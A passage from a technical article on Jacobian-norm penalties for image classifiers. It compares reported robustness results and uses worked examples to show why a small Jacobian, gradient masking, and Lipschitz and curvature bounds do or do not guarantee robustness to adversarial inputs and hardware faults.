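| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | None | 89.5% | 69.2% |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | Squared Frobenius norm | 93.6% | 87.6% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.03 | None | 89.5% | 70.3% |
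| ℓ∞, budget 0.03 | Sum of absolute entries | 92.8% | 88.7% |

With so little training data, the penalty also improved ordinary accuracy. The ℓ∞ budget was a tenth of the 0.3 that Dangarikar and Merkel used on the same digits. The experiment did not include adversarial training.

#### The two-to-infinity norm

In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) penalise a norm of the Jacobian that measures the effect of the most influential input value. For each input value, they take the ℓ2 length of the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to that value, and the norm is the largest of these lengths. In the example network, it is 7, from the third input.

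Tsyganov and colleagues' main contribution is a reliable way to estimate this norm. Roth and colleagues' version of the power method can get stuck on the wrong row. For the 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, it returns 1 instead of 2 about 30% of the time, because a random start can lead it to the smaller row, where it stays. Tsyganov and colleagues use random vectors of +1s and −1s to identify the largest row, then compute its length exactly.

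They trained residual networks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and attacked them with two steps of projected gradient descent.

| Penalty | CIFAR-100 under attack | TinyImageNet under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| Frobenius norm | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Two-to-infinity norm | 14.5% | 23.4% |

A gain of about three points against a two-step attack is small, and again the experiment included no adversarially trained network for comparison. The best CIFAR-100 network on the leaderboard has 44.78% accuracy under the much stronger AutoAttack, but this comparison is rough because network size and budget differ. The norm may also be a poor match for the attack, because by the theorem of Roth and colleagues it corresponds to attacks with an ℓ1 budget. Those attacks concentrate the change on one input value, while common gradient attacks change nearly every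 pixel.

#### Layer-wise penalties

In 2014, Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio penalised each layer's Jacobian instead of the whole network's to reduce computation. According to Hoffman and colleagues, later researchers reported that this lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs and hardly improved robustness.

Martnishn (2026) revived the idea in *DREG* with a penalty based on each neuron's squared activation slope times the squared length of its incoming weights. The penalty adds up these products within each layer and averages the sums over the layers. In 960 training runs on eight datasets, average accuracy was 76.70% with this penalty, 76.36% with a penalty on the loss gradient and 76.27% with no penalty. The gain over no penalty is statistically significant but small. The noisy datasets had wrong training labels or Gaussian noise in heart recordings. Martnishn did not test attacks and warns against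 applying the results to them.

### Why the size of the Jacobian is not enough

#### The margin can shrink too

Scaling down all the outputs shrinks the Jacobian but leaves every decision unchanged, as an earlier section showed. The problem goes further in ReLU networks without biases. Wu and Li use the fact that the output of such a network equals its Jacobian times the input. The example network has no biases, and at x = (1, 1, 0.5) the gradient indeed gives 0 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 0.5. The first-order distance to the boundary is then

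|g·x| / ‖g‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the input. The length of the gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. In the example network, the cosine is 0.044 and ‖x‖₂ is 1.5, which gives the distance of 0.066.

A Jacobian penalty can still help because the ordinary loss counteracts it by favouring a large margin. If g·x has to stay at a given value, the shortest g points along x, and this choice also maximises the distance. Walker and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where the loss on each training example can change independently of the others. Under a limit on the Jacobian and offsets, the classifier with the lowest loss has Jacobian rows that are multiples of the training input. A penalty strong enough to force the Jacobian to zero makes the network constant within each linear region, and its accuracy collapses.

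The early experiments suggest that margins shrank along with the Jacobian norm. In the MNIST tests of Jakubovitz and Giryes, the penalty reduced the average Frobenius norm from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, but the input change that DeepFool needed to alter the prediction grew only by a factor of 1.7. If the margins had stayed the same, that change should have grown by about as much as the norm fell. Hoffman and colleagues observed that weight decay cut the Jacobian norm by a factor of seven on MNIST and smoothed the decision boundaries, but did not necessarily move them away from the data. A small Jacobian norm is therefore informative only when compared with the margin.

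#### The Jacobian can change within the budget

At x = (1, 1, 1), the second hidden neuron of the example network is off and the gradient is (2, −1, 1). Its length is 2.4, less than a third of its length at (1, 1, 0.5). With y = 2, the first-order formula gives a distance of 0.82 to the boundary. The true distance is only 0.53, because raising x₂ and lowering x₃ switches the second neuron on, which changes the gradient to (0, −3, 7). A penalty on the Jacobian at (1, 1, 1) alone does not account for this larger gradient.

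In a smooth network, the same effect appears as curvature. If the second derivative of the loss is at most ν in every direction, an ℓ2 attack of size ε can raise the loss by up to

ε‖∇ₓL‖₂ + ½νε²

With a gradient of length 0.1, a curvature of 100 and a budget of 0.1, the gradient contributes 0.01 and the curvature up to 0.5. Reducing the gradient further would barely change the total.

Adversarial training deals with this problem because it looks for harmful inputs throughout the perturbation budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. They then penalised the curvature directly and obtained similar robustness.

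Roth and colleagues obtained the same robustness by penalising the Jacobian, but their penalised networks also stayed close to linear over the whole training budget, while the ordinary network developed large singular values a short distance from each image. One version of their penalty may help to explain this, because it partly penalises curvature. It measures ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖², where f is the network's output, so it takes a full step of size ε in the worst direction v and includes any neuron that switches on along the way.

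#### A gradient can vanish near a boundary

Gradient masking can also occur without randomness. Suppose we multiply the output of the example network by 100. At x = (1, 1, 0.5), y becomes 50 and the network gives class A a probability of almost 1. The length of the loss gradient falls from 2.9 to about 10⁻¹⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability rounds to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and the fast gradient sign method leaves the input unchanged. But the boundary is only 0.05 away in the ℓ∞ norm, and an attacker can find it by following the gradient of y instead of the gradient of the loss.

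Hoffman and colleagues ran into this problem with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network with its outputs divided by a constant called the temperature. The network seemed robust when they computed gradient attacks at one temperature, but was fragile when they computed them at another.

Training can lower a penalty on the loss gradient by scaling the network's outputs up, and a penalty on the Jacobian by scaling them down. Neither change moves the decision boundary, so either penalty can fall without making the network's classifications more robust.

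The Jacobian can also be zero close to a boundary. If we subtract 0.1 from the output of the original example network, then at x = (0, 0.2, 0.1) both hidden neurons are off, so y is −0.1, the class is B and every derivative is zero. The first-order formula therefore gives an infinite distance to the boundary, but changing the input to (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) switches on the first neuron, raises y to 0.2 and changes the class. A gradient attack that starts at x has no gradient to follow. Projected gradient descent can avoid this problem by starting at a random point near x. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the first neuron is on at about one in four starting points, which gives the attack a gradient to follow. Twenty random restarts would therefore almost certainly find an adversarial example.

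### What a global bound adds

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, changing any input by δ changes the output by at most L‖δ‖₂. This bound holds even where the function is curved, so the boundary is at least the margin divided by L away from the input. The product of the matrix norms is a Lipschitz constant, and is about 7.65 for the example network. The table compares the distance it guarantees with the local estimate, both in the ℓ2 norm.

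| Input | First-order estimate | Lipschitz guarantee | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

At the second input, the local estimate overstates the true distance, and the guaranteed distance is only half of that true distance because it is based on the steepest slope found anywhere.

Designers can build every layer so that it never enlarges a change. This stops the product of the norms from growing with depth and makes L at most 1 for the whole network. With several classes, the guaranteed distance is then the margin divided by √2, because the highest score can fall while another rises.

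A global bound on the Jacobian's norm restricts the network everywhere, including regions that contain no images. Roth and colleagues point out that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. A global bound prevents those sharp changes, although they do no harm. In their experiments, a penalty on the norms of the weight matrices had almost no effect on the singular values of the Jacobian near the data and did not make the network much more robust.

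Curvature bounds offer a compromise between a local estimate and a global guarantee. If M limits how fast the gradient can change, the margin m cannot reach zero until ε‖g‖₂ + ½Mε² = m. The guaranteed distance is therefore

(√(‖g‖₂² + 2Mm) − ‖g‖₂) / M

For a margin of 0.5, a local gradient of length 0.2 and an M of 1, this gives 0.82. A Lipschitz constant of 1 alone would guarantee 0.5, while the first-order formula would predict 2.5. A small Jacobian therefore gives a larger guarantee when there is a limit on how fast it can grow.

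A useful M is hard to find for a deep network. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that if no layer enlarges a change to its input, measured in the ℓ2 norm, M is at most the sum of the layers' own curvature bounds. This sum can then be used as a penalty during training. The method needs smooth activation functions, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero.

Randomised smoothing also produces a global Lipschitz bound, but by averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input instead of restricting the layers. A change δ to the input lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, according to the formula of Cohen and colleagues, so this quantity has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any base classifier. The certified ImageNet results described earlier depend on this bound.

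### Hardware faults

None of these experiments broke any part of a network. No published experiment appears to penalise the input Jacobian and then measure tolerance of hardware faults. The closest work is the crash-variance penalty of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, which acts on the derivatives with respect to the neurons instead of the inputs.

The first-order formulas predict that a smaller input Jacobian helps against faults in the input, such as dead pixels, because a smaller gradient means a smaller crash variance. They make no definite prediction for faults inside the network. A layer's errors reach the output through the derivatives after that layer, and these could stay large if training reduces the penalty by shrinking the derivatives before it.

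Results for dropout suggest that a network can become more tolerant of crashes even as its input Jacobian grows. Dropout improved crash tolerance in tests by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, but it raised the norm of the input Jacobian by 60% in CIFAR-10 tests by Hoffman and colleagues. Hoffman's group did not crash any neurons, so this is only indirect evidence.

A layer-wise penalty would be a more plausible way to protect against internal faults than a penalty on the input Jacobian. Adding the previous section's pair of cancelling neurons to the example network changes neither the input Jacobian nor a penalty on it, but the penalty in *DREG* rises from 11 to 117 if it includes the output layer.
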